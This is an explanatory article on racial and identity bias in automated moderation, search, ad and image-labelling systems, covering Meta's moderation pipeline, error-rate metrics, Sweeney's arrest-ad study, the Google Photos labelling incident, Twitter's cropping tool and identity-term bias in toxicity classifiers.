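# Racial and identity bias in automated moderation of online speech

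## What are automated moderation tools, and when is one biased?

Automated moderation is the use of software to detect, remove, hide or demote posts on an online platform, or to suspend accounts, with or without human review. Large social networks depend on it because their users publish more than any staff could read. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that hundreds of billions of pieces of content were produced on the two platforms in three months, and that it removed less than 1% of them. The software enforces each company's own rules against hate speech, harassment, nudity, threats, fraud and much else.

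Since the late 2010s, researchers have been testing whether automated moderation tools misjudge speech by and about particular social groups, including Black, LGBTQ, disabled and Muslim users. Critics complain of both over-moderation, in which a platform removes speech that its rules allow, and under-moderation, in which it leaves up speech that its rules forbid. The same group can face both when its members' harmless posts are removed while abuse against them stays online.

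### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a stranger insults a woman on a bus, and she posts a photo of the seat on Facebook with a caption that repeats the insult and condemns it. Meta's rules allow people to quote abuse to condemn it, so the post should stay up.

Automated moderation can start before a user publishes a post. Meta's software warns users whose drafts look like violations, so that they can rewrite them. More than 100 million pieces of content triggered this warning in one 12-week period in 2023, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a paper from the Oversight Board, the panel of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions.

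The system next compares the photograph with material that the platform has already judged. Software reduces the photograph to a short string of digits that identifies it, then looks for the same string in a stored collection, which Meta calls a Media Matching Service bank. If a reviewer has ruled that an image breaks the rules, the system can remove later copies without another review. This is a sensible way to deal with a known terrorist video, but it also multiplies a reviewer's mistakes. The Oversight Board describes how a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank, and the system then removed it across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

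The bus photograph is new, so nothing matches, and the post goes to a classifier, a program that assigns a post to a category, such as hate speech, usually by giving it a score. Meta's classifiers estimate how likely a post is to break a rule, and the company also weighs how severe the violation would be and how fast the post is spreading. Someone at the company has to set a threshold, the score above which the system flags or removes a post. To use invented numbers, a platform might remove everything above 0.95, send anything between 0.70 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and leave the rest alone. A caption containing a slur could easily land in the middle band or above it.

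The threshold is a policy decision, and a company can change it quickly. At the start of the Israel–Gaza conflict in 2023, Meta temporarily lowered its thresholds for hate speech, incitement, bullying and graphic violence, for content from Israel and Gaza in every language, without changing the classifiers. Meta missed fewer violations but also removed a great deal of speech that broke no rule.

When a post crosses the threshold, the platform can remove it or demote it. Demotion leaves the post online but shows it to fewer people, often without telling the author. When Meta restored a video of hostages whom Hamas had seized in Israel, for example, it added a warning screen and kept the video out of recommendations. Violations also count against the account, and because software works so quickly, they can accumulate and disable it. An account's behaviour can lead to suspension too. Meta suspended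 the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes on 17 October 2026. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a company spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, then gave a different explanation the next day.

If the woman's post falls in the middle band, a reviewer reads it. Until recently that reviewer was a person, often working for an outside contractor. If the platform removes the post, she can appeal, but a person may not review the appeal. In an Oversight Board case about footage of a strike at Gaza's Al-Shifa hospital, software removed the post and then rejected the appeal, both times based on a classifier score. In the European Union, where users have a legal right to challenge such decisions, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million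 decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission. That is not the error rate for all moderation, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have been wronged.

### Word lists, trained classifiers and language models

The oldest tools are word lists. The platform lists forbidden terms, and the software flags any post that contains one. A list is cheap, and anyone who can see it can tell why it flagged a post. But it ignores how a word is used, so it treats the woman's caption and the stranger's shout the same way. Users can also dodge it easily. They write "unalive" for death and "c0vid" for the disease, or post slices of watermelon to refer to Palestine.

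Trained classifiers replaced the list with examples. People called annotators read thousands of comments and label each one as, say, hateful or acceptable. A program then adjusts its internal numbers until its scores match those labels as closely as possible, and it can then score posts that no annotator has seen. The finished classifier contains statistical associations between patterns of words (or pixels) and the annotators' labels, rather than written rules. These associations let it flag an insult that appears on no list, but they can also produce errors that nobody intended.

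The best-known classifier of this kind is Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. A newspaper's or forum's software sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, which estimates roughly how likely a reader is to find the comment rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. Because the score estimates likelihood rather than severity, a mild but unmistakable insult can score as high as a vicious one. Jigsaw doesn't remove comments itself; each customer picks a threshold and decides what happens to comments that score above it. A wrong score therefore shows a fault in the classifier, but doesn't show that any website took a comment down. Researchers studying bias often chose Perspective because outsiders could send it test sentences and see the scores.

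Jigsaw will end its Perspective API service after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and will not directly help customers move to another tool. Jigsaw's stated reason is that AI has advanced and "there is now less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area".

Classifiers of this generation often missed context that a person would notice immediately. One of the Oversight Board's early cases concerned a Brazilian Instagram post that showed the symptoms of breast cancer in eight photographs. Meta's nudity rule makes an exception for health education, and the words "Breast Cancer" were at the top of the image in Portuguese, but an image classifier removed the post anyway. Meta then improved how its systems read text in images. Over 30 days in 2023, the change helped send 2,500 posts to human reviewers that the older system would have removed.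 Meta's automated systems made the opposite error with a Polish post that urged transgender people to kill themselves. The post included a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag and a reference to "curtains that hang themselves". The systems missed the meaning, and the post stayed up.

The newest tools are large language models (LLMs), general text models that can check a post against a rule written in ordinary language. The platform gives the model the post and the rule, including its exceptions, and asks whether the post breaks the rule. In principle, the model can detect that the woman is quoting an insult to condemn it, and can give a reason for its decision. When the policy changes, the platform rewrites the instructions instead of paying for a new set of labels.

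In practice, the newer method overlaps with the older one. Meta trained its moderation models partly on past decisions by human reviewers in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*. A model trained this way draws on both the written rule and how people applied it in the past, including any habitual mistakes. The newer tools also don't fully replace the older ones, since a platform can run matching banks, classifiers and LLMs on the same post.

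### How far automation had gone by late 2026

According to the Oversight Board, machines already made most moderation decisions before LLMs arrived. In 2026, Meta, at least, began using software in the review step, which had relied on human judgement.

WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* noted that in 2025 Meta wrote that large language models (LLMs) had begun to outperform people in selected policy areas. On 19 March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps, wherever they consistently beat its existing methods, and would rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools were based on LLMs and named Accenture among the firms that had supplied human moderators. Meta said people would still make the most serious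 decisions, such as those about appeals by users whose accounts it had disabled and reports to the police.

According to the test results in the announcement, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. They also worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older systems had covered about 80 languages. These are large gains, but the listed results all concern fraud, impersonation, account theft or sexual solicitation. None covers hate speech or harassment, where the meaning of a word depends most on who is speaking to whom.

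By June, LLMs had replaced people on about half of all review requests, and Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to *Financial Times* figures that Wallace relays. Meta told the newspaper that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. The first figure is relative, so if reviewers got 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, the models would get 87 wrong. It is also an average, so the models could still do worse than people in some languages or on some kinds of speech.

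Some of Meta's own staff think the systems do badly in just these areas. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that employees told the *Guardian* in November that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that should stay. Meta rejects the criticism. Outsiders have little evidence to settle the dispute, because the employees spoke anonymously and Meta relies on an internal test. In March, the Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*) welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and asked Meta to publish its test results.

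TikTok has gone further, measured by the share of removals that no person reviews. Drecksler (2026) reports from the company's own disclosures that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them by automated means alone, and that its moderators for the region fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738. According to Social Media Today, TikTok said 97.6% of its automated decisions in the previous half-year proved correct. If the 2.4% error rate held steady into 2026, about 2.3 million automated removals in those six months would have been wrong.

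### Counting the errors

According to the European Commission, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. But "accuracy" can mean several things, and the usual measures don't reliably show whether a tool treats groups alike.

The two error rates that matter most here are the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts that a tool wrongly flags, and the false negative rate, which is the share of violating posts that it misses. For example, two groups of users might each post 10,000 items, 200 of which break the rules. If the tool catches 180 of those 200 in each group, its false negative rate is 10% for both. But its false positive rates differ if it wrongly removes 1% of group A's harmless posts and 2% of group B's.

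| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Harmless posts removed | 98 | 196 |
| Violating posts | 200 | 200 |
| Violating posts caught | 180 | 180 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 2% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy (all correct decisions) | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Precision (correct removals out of all removals) | 65% | 48% |

Members of group B lose twice as many harmless posts as members of group A, although they break the rules equally often. The tool's overall accuracy across all 20,000 posts is still 98.3%, and a company could publish that figure in good faith. Most posts are harmless and most harmless posts stay up, so the figure mainly reflects the easiest correct decisions. A tool that removed nothing would be 98.0% accurate, which is higher than this tool's accuracy for group B.

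The difference in overall accuracy is even smaller when the group is small. If group A posted 90,000 items and group B still posted 10,000, overall accuracy would be 98.7%, compared with 98.8% if both groups had the lower false positive rate. A doubled rate of wrongful removal would be easy to miss in a difference of a tenth of a percentage point.

Meta publishes its precision, which Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines as the share of the content the company acted on that broke the rules. To estimate it, Meta has people re-examine a sample of that content, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties. Precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Precision is more informative than accuracy because it excludes the many posts Meta left alone. The choice of denominator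 greatly changes the error rate. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta could describe the same mistaken removals as fewer than one in every 1,000 pieces of content or as about one in ten removals.

Precision differs from the false positive rate and can mislead in comparisons between groups. In a hypothetical group C, 400 of the 10,000 posts break the rules. The tool again catches 90% of violations and wrongly removes 1% of harmless posts, which makes 360 correct removals and 96 wrong ones. Precision is 79% for group C and 65% for group A, although a harmless post runs the same risk in both. When groups break the rules at different rates, it is mathematically impossible for an imperfect tool to have equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal precision, so someone has to choose which equality matters. For a person who has broken no rule, the obvious candidate is the false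 positive rate.

Meta's figures cannot be used to calculate the false positive rate for each group. They are platform-wide averages, and the company samples posts it has acted on, whereas a false positive rate also requires a count of the harmless posts it left alone. An average can hide a brief rise in errors as well as a high error rate for one group. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled false positives for a "very brief period" in late 2025, in a quarter when the rate of mistakes was otherwise steady. Platforms often lack the user information needed to break errors down by race or sexuality, so researchers outside the companies tend to run a classifier on a collection of labelled posts and compare its errors across groups. Such a test can isolate the classifier's behaviour very precisely, but it cannot show what happened to real users, because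 that also depends on the platform's threshold, reviewers and appeals.

All of these measures depend on knowing which posts are harmless, which in practice means relying on the judgment of the people who labelled the sample. If they misread a phrase the same way the classifier does, a wrongful removal counts as a correct one.

### Unequal errors, disparate impact and intent

People who call a moderation tool biased may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

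The narrowest claim of bias is that error rates are unequal, as they are for groups A and B. This can happen even if nobody treats the groups differently. If a classifier tends to give one group's harmless posts somewhat higher scores, a single threshold for everyone will flag more of them. An analyst can group the errors by who wrote the post or by whom it is about, and should say which, because wrongful removals affect authors, while missed abuse mainly affects its targets.

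Disparate impact, a broader notion from American employment law, means that a rule or tool burdens one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Unequal error rates are one cause, but a tool that makes no errors can also have a disparate impact if the rule itself burdens one group more. Suppose a platform bans a slur in every context, and the people it was coined to insult now use it affectionately among themselves. Software that enforces the ban perfectly will remove their conversations, and an audit that checks removals against the written rule will find no errors. Improving the classifier cannot fix this. A disparity in removals also does not prove that the tool errs more often for one group, since the groups may differ in how often they break a defensible rule.

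Intentional discrimination means that someone set out to treat a group worse, or chose a rule because of whom it would hurt. Error rates alone seldom establish this. Brazil's presidential election of October 2026 produced a dispute about intent, though it concerned political candidates rather than social groups. President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his posts to favour his opponent, and Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical faults. The electoral prosecutor's office replied, as Wallace recounts, that the errors varied by candidate, which in its view undermined the technical explanation. But a technical fault can affect one side more than the other, just as a classifier's errors can, so the variation does not rule out a technical cause. To judge intent, a court would want to know who set the restrictions, what they knew about the effects, and what they did once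 they knew. The Brazilian court had ordered Meta to explain how its AI tool treats content about each candidate, but according to the prosecutors Meta had not fully done so.

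## Which cases of biased search and image labelling are documented?

Before researchers turned to moderation in the late 2010s, others had found racial bias in the software that ranks search results, chooses advertisements and labels photographs. This software seldom takes posts down, but like automated moderation, it uses scores learned from examples, lists of forbidden words, and filters that companies don't always test well. The causes of the bias differ from case to case, and some repairs didn't remove them.

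### Arrest ads beside Black names

In 2012 a Google search for "Latanya Sweeney" produced an ad reading "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The ad came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. Sweeney, a Harvard researcher, checked the company's database and found no arrest record under her name. Searches for three women named Jill brought up neutral ads from the same company, although its database held arrest records under their names.

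Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, tested whether this was a pattern. She took 63 first names that earlier studies had found much more common among either Black or white babies, and collected 2,184 full names of real people who had them. Among the people whose photographs she could find, 88% of those with Black-identifying names appeared to be Black, and 96% of those with white-identifying names appeared to be white. She then searched for each full name on Google.com and on Reuters.com, which carried ads supplied by Google, and cleared the browser's history before each search.

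| | Black-identifying names | White-identifying names |
|---|---|---|
| Full names searched | 835 | 1,349 |
| Instant Checkmate ads on Reuters.com | 488 | 638 |
| Of those, ads with the word "arrest" | 291 (60%) | 308 (48%) |
| Instant Checkmate ads on Google.com | 366 | 66 |
| Of those, ads suggesting an arrest | 335 (92%) | 53 (80%) |

On Reuters.com, Instant Checkmate ads were about 25% more likely to mention an arrest when the name searched was Black-identifying. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times. The percentages for Google.com understate the difference there because Instant Checkmate ads rarely appeared beside white-identifying names. Some names were exceptions, such as Dustin, a white-identifying name for which 81% of Instant Checkmate ads on Reuters.com included the word "arrest".

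Sweeney could not say who was responsible for the difference. Google let an advertiser supply several versions of an ad for the same search. Each version began with an equal chance of appearing, and the software then showed whichever drew more clicks more often. If people clicked on "Arrested?" more readily beside "Jermaine" than beside "Jill", the software could learn to show it more often beside "Jermaine", even without data on race. Instant Checkmate could also have supplied more arrest ads for Black-identifying names. Its founders told Sweeney that they had given Google the same text for groups of last names, not first names, which would suggest that clicks caused the difference. But few people search for any one full name, so the software would probably have needed to pool clicks across names, and Sweeney couldn't check whether it did.

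Google replied that its advertising system "does not conduct any racial profiling" and that advertisers choose their own keywords, according to The Markup (2020), a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology companies. That reply addresses intentional discrimination, whereas Sweeney found disparate impact. She used a rule of thumb from American employment law, under which regulators look for discrimination when one group receives a benefit at less than 80% of another group's rate. On Reuters.com, 40% of the company's ads for Black-identifying names were neutral, compared with 52% for white-identifying names, a ratio of 77%.

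### Does search only reflect what people look for?

For years, Safiya Noble, now a professor at UCLA, told her students to search Google for "Black girls". The top results were pornographic, while "White girls" brought up much tamer pages. Noble described this in *Bitch* magazine in 2012 and again in her book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). Google soon changed the results without an official statement, and by 2020 the same search returned links to groups such as Black Girls Code.

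Google had not made the same fix in its advertising business. In July 2020 The Markup entered "Black girls" into Keyword Planner, a tool that suggests search terms for advertisers to buy ads against. Of the 435 suggestions it returned, Google's own filter marked 203 as "adult ideas", and many of the other 232 were also pornographic. "Latina girls", "Asian girls" and the equivalent searches for boys also produced mostly pornographic terms. "White girls" and "White boys" produced no suggestions at all. Pornography featuring white people is common, so an earlier block seems a likelier explanation than a lack of material, but Google did not explain the difference. After reporters contacted the company, it apparently blocked suggestions for any phrase that combined a race or ethnicity with "boys" or "girls".

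LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, told the reporters that Google's software reflected what was already on the internet. In her view, pornography companies had linked their pages to the phrase "Black girls" more effectively than people writing for young Black women had. She wanted Google to change the tool, but she also wanted Black-owned businesses to publish more and choose better keywords. A Google spokeswoman agreed that biases in the wider culture can become part of the company's algorithms.

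Noble replied that the other material already existed. She had found many Black communities online that represented themselves quite differently, but "search engines didn't quite seem to sync up with that".

The mirror defence may well explain where the association came from, though only Google has the click records that would show how much demand, pornographers' skill with keywords, and its own ranking rules each contributed to Noble's results. The defence is a weaker justification for showing those results. A teenager looking for a magazine and a customer looking for pornography may type the same two words, so Google has to decide which of them to serve first. It changed the results after Noble's article and blocked the suggestions within days of the reporters' questions, and neither account suggests that the web or its users had changed in the meantime. The Markup's *Can Big Tech Fix Its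 Racist Algorithms?* (2020) argues that a human salesperson asked how to reach Black girls would be unlikely to answer with a list of pornographic terms.

### The blocked slogans on YouTube

A block list meant to stop offensive suggestions can also hide the people it should protect. Google Ads let advertisers search by phrase for YouTube videos and channels to advertise on. The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021) reports that the tool blocked searches for "Black Lives Matter" and "Black power" but allowed "White lives matter" and "White power", and offered more than 100 million videos and channels for "White power".

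Reporters tested 62 racial and social justice terms chosen with four advocacy groups and researchers at Harvard's Shorenstein Center. To distinguish blocked phrases from those that matched no videos, they also entered random strings of letters and compared the codes the tool returned. The refused slogans returned the same code as profanities, while the random strings returned a different one. The tool also refused "Muslim fashion" but accepted "Christian fashion" and "Jewish fashion", and it allowed anti-Muslim phrases such as "White sharia".

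Google's policy against letting advertisers target people by "identity and belief" could explain some of these blocks, but not why "White power" was available. Google never said how it had built the list. Plausibly, someone had added controversial phrases one at a time without checking their counterparts. Brands had boycotted YouTube in 2017 because their ads ran beside hateful videos, so Google had a commercial reason to keep ads away from controversy.

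After the reporters shared their findings, Google blocked the hate terms they had pointed out in that comparison. In a companion investigation into hate terms, The Markup (2021) found that advertisers could still use 14 of the terms on its list, about one in six, after Google said it had addressed the problem. Google did not unblock the racial justice terms. It had refused about a third of the 62 when the investigation began, and afterwards it refused more than 80% of them, including "Black excellence" and "antiracism". It also made its treatment of the four tested religions equal by refusing words like "fashion" and "parenting" with the name of any of them.

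Google also changed the code so that a newly blocked phrase looked the same as gibberish. Outsiders could no longer use this method to learn which terms were blocked or whether Google later unblocked any.

The block made some videos harder for advertisers to find but did not remove any from YouTube. The affected videos included a home fitness instructor's fundraiser for Black Lives Matter and news reports from NBC, and the block could also have hidden videos critical of the movement from advertisers. YouTube shares advertising revenue with eligible creators, so some may have lost money, but the investigation did not measure how much.

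### Photographs of people, labelled as apes

On 28 June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that the new Google Photos app, which sorts photographs by what they show, had labelled a series of pictures of him and a Black friend at a concert "gorillas", as he recalled in WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla*. The app had correctly recognised his brother's graduation.

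Google apologised. Yonatan Zunger, one of its senior engineers, told Alciné that obscured faces and the "different contrast processing needed for different skin tones and lighting" could confuse image recognition, according to NDTV. Two former employees who had worked on the technology later said in The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) that Google had trained the system on too few photographs of Black people and had not asked enough employees to try the feature before its release.

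A classifier trained on many photographs of white people and few of Black people can learn to rely on light skin as a sign that a picture shows a person. More diverse testers might have caught the error, but they would not have removed its cause.

Facebook made a similar mistake in 2021, when people who watched a *Daily Mail* video of Black men got a prompt asking whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". Darci Groves, a former employee, publicised the prompt, according to Newser's *Video of Black Men Labeled 'Primates' on Facebook* (2021). Facebook called it an "unacceptable error", apologised and switched off the feature that recommended topics. The video had been online for more than a year, but WNYC's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021) does not report how long the prompt had appeared. Facebook said it was investigating the cause.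 It could have been a shortage of training photographs or a fault in the step that turned the video's contents into a suggested topic.

### Is blocking the label a repair?

Google's immediate remedy was to stop its app from using the word "gorilla". WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) described a test with 40,000 images, many of animals. The app found pandas and poodles, but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it had blocked all four words.

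The block seems to have widened since WIRED's test, when searches for baboons and orangutans still worked. When The New York Times tested 44 images in 2023, Google Photos found neither animal, though it recognised most others. Apple's app had the same gap, and found a "gorilla" only where the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Google Lens, which searches the web from a photograph, did not name a gorilla but returned pictures of other gorillas. So Google's software could probably recognise the animal, and the company chose to block the label.

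Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported the block "at least for a while". People rarely need to find a gorilla in their photographs, and with billions of users even a rare error will insult someone. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, asked how people could trust the software for other tasks if the companies hadn't solved this problem.

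Mitchell's argument is convincing for a photo app, where losing the feature matters little. But a block restricts the software's output, and the underlying confusion can remain. Years after the Photos incident, a person familiar with the matter told the newspaper, a Nest home security camera under development at Google mistook some Black people for animals. Google caught the error in internal testing and fixed it before customers had access. The block also prevents outsiders from checking whether the classifier has improved. Google Photos users can now opt in to a separate search feature that uses Google's Gemini models, according to Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*. The 2023 test may therefore not describe what they find today.

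### A test too small to find the problem

Twitter tested its photo-cropping tool for racial bias before releasing it in 2018 and found none. Two years later, users began posting pictures in which the tool had kept a white face and cropped out a Black one.

The tool's developers trained it on eye-tracking data to score each point in a photograph by how likely it was to attract the eye. The tool then cropped the photograph around the highest-scoring point.

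Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes the original test. Engineers put two faces from different groups into one image, recorded which face had the highest-scoring point, and did this 200 times for each pair of groups. The company admitted it should have published the method.

Twitter's researchers then ran a much larger test, using 10,000 random pairings of celebrity photographs for each comparison (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, *Image Cropping on Twitter*, 2021). Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports the results as distances from an even split, which means the tool chose the white person over the Black person about 54% of the time and the woman over the man about 58% of the time. The racial gap was wider among women (57% to 43%) than among men (52% to 48%).

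The small sample largely explains why the first test missed the racial gap. In 200 trials, a tool with no preference would usually choose one group between 86 and 114 times by chance. A tool that favoured white faces 54% of the time would choose them about 108 times, which is within that range. The gap between men and women should have produced a result of about 116, just outside the range, so the small sample does not fully explain why the test missed it. Bad luck or a different set of faces must also have played a part. The larger test was also limited. Its margin of error of one percentage point covers only chance in which photographs were drawn from the collection, and the collection held only 213 photographs of white women, all of them well known.

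Contrast between skin and background may partly explain the disparity. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately, instead of joining two together, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, while the preference for women remained. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. A Twitter user's informal experiment with faces on a white background had favoured Black people. The researchers call this explanation speculative and add that it would not excuse the disparity.

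The researchers are more confident about a second cause, the rule of cropping around a single point. Under this rule, a tiny difference in scores can decide who appears. If two faces score 0.51 and 0.49 (invented figures), everyone who posts that photograph gets a crop centred on the first. Users had also complained that the tool cropped to women's bodies. The researchers found little sign of this in 100 photographs of each sex. About three in each group were cropped away from the head, usually to something like the number on a sports shirt.

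Twitter published the code, so outsiders could rerun the analysis, but it was less clear what data the tool had been trained on. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, an outside study, notes that the company's researchers listed three public datasets, while an earlier Twitter blog post also mentioned "some third-party saliency data".

Twitter could have adjusted the scores until each group was chosen half the time. Yee and colleagues argued against relying on this, because the tool would still decide for users who mattered most in a photograph. In May 2021 Twitter's phone apps began showing photographs of standard proportions in full and letting users preview them before posting.

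## Why do words that name a group raise a toxicity score?

Early versions of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier gave high scores to innocuous sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the errors to identity terms, the words that name a social group, such as "gay", "Black" or "Muslim". The training examples included too few ordinary uses of these words. Most of the training comments that contained "gay", for example, were probably insults.

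### How a group's name becomes a warning sign

The classifier learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Annotators had labelled each comment as toxic or not, without marking which words made it toxic. If they labelled "you gay idiot" toxic, training would raise the score of all three words. "You" also appears in thousands of harmless comments, which lower its score again. "Idiot" seldom does, so its score rightly stays high. The score for "gay" depends on how many harmless comments contain it.

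There were few. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, and about 9.6% of the comments in a test sample from the same source were toxic. Bayes' rule converts these figures into the chance that a comment containing the word is toxic:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) ÷ P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 0.58

In 100,000 such comments, 9,600 would be toxic, and 288 of those would contain "gay". The word would appear in 500 comments altogether, 212 of them harmless. For a classifier with no other information about a comment, the presence of "gay" would raise the best estimate of the chance of toxicity from 9.6% to 58%.

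The same calculation gives very different results for other terms that Dixon and colleagues counted.

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
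| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The figures for rare terms are rough, since 0.02% of the toxic comments is only two or three comments. "Black" and "white" also describe the color of things like cars and cats, and these harmless uses keep the figures for both words low.

A real classifier also uses the rest of the comment. But the other words in "I am a gay man" offer little evidence either way, so "gay" can dominate the score. Dixon and colleagues trained a type of neural network that can take context into account, so in principle it could have learned to tell an insult from a self-description. But the training data had so few harmless examples of the word that ignoring the difference added very little to the network's training error.

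Comments containing "gay" were toxic more often than others on those talk pages, so 58% is a sensible estimate of the chance that a randomly chosen comment is toxic if all one knows is that it contains the word. But a moderator has to judge a particular comment, and a site that removed every comment scoring above 0.5 because of that word would delete all 212 harmless comments along with the 288 toxic ones.

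The association between mentions of gay people and toxicity also appears outside Wikipedia. For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues had annotators label 1.8 million comments from online forums for toxicity, and a subset for the groups they mentioned. About 28% of comments that mentioned homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Most of the comments about gay people were still harmless, so predicting toxicity from such a mention can be wrong on these forums too.

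### Searching for abuse

Researchers can make the imbalance worse by the way they collect examples. Abusive posts are rare. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate of between 0.1% and 3% of tweets, so a random sample of 10,000 might contain as few as ten. Finding abusive posts takes much less work if researchers search for words that tend to accompany abuse, or look up people who post a lot of it.

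For *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) searched Twitter for common slurs and noted which terms and accounts kept coming up. They then collected 136,052 tweets using 17 search terms, including "islam terrorism", "feminazi" and the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist remarks. They labelled 16,914 of the tweets, and the 1,972 they labelled racist came from nine users.

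Wiegand and colleagues found that a single account, named "Vile Islam", had written 99% of the racist tweets in the dataset, and that two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier trained on these tweets learns to identify racism from one person's vocabulary and preoccupations, and has hardly any examples of other kinds of racism to learn from.

The most common words in the racist tweets were "islam" and "muslims", which people also need for ordinary conversation about the religion. Waseem and Hovy knew this, and chose their search terms partly so that the data would include harmless tweets with the same words. The strongest signs of racism for their classifier, which worked with short strings of letters, still included "slam", "isla" and "musl".

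Wiegand and colleagues showed that even words that name no group can pick up such an association. Many of the sexist tweets in the dataset complained about women as football commentators. They trained a classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that contained "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were, so it wrongly flagged at least two-thirds of the harmless ones.

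Other datasets collected by topic had similar faults. In one, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. In another, Arabic first names such as Nahid were strongly associated with abuse. These datasets came from different websites as well as different searches, so the method of collection may not explain the whole difference from the Wikipedia figures. The Wikipedia comments were much closer to a random sample and still showed the bias, so it can arise without a keyword search.

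The usual way of testing a classifier hides the problem. Researchers normally hold back part of a dataset and test the classifier on it, but the held-back tweets come from the same searches and the same prolific authors as the training tweets. Wiegand and colleagues' classifier scored about 80 out of 100 on held-back tweets from Waseem and Hovy's data, measured by F1, which combines precision with the share of abuse caught. It scored between 53 and 62 on five other datasets.

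### Adding harmless examples

If too few harmless mentions cause the bias, adding some should reduce it. Dixon and colleagues took sentences containing the most affected terms from Wikipedia articles and assumed the sentences were harmless. They checked 1,000 of them and found that 99.5% were. For each term, they added enough sentences to lower the share of toxic examples to that of the whole dataset, which took only 4,620 additions in total. They did this separately for comments of different lengths because short comments were more often toxic. As a control, they trained another classifier with the same number of randomly chosen additions from Wikipedia.

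To test the result, they wrote sentence templates and filled the blanks with about 50 different identity terms. Whichever term is used, "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" should be harmless and "___ people are gross and universally terrible" should be toxic. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, with correct labels that few people would dispute.

They then calculated the false positive rate for the sentences with each term, took its distance from the overall rate, and added up the distances:

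False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|, summed over every term t

A classifier that treated all the terms alike would score zero. The team did the same for false negative rates. They also used the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, to check that the fix hadn't made the classifier worse on ordinary comments. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1.

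| | No additions | Random additions | Harmless sentences with identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance between terms' false positive rates and the overall rate | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| The same total for false negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

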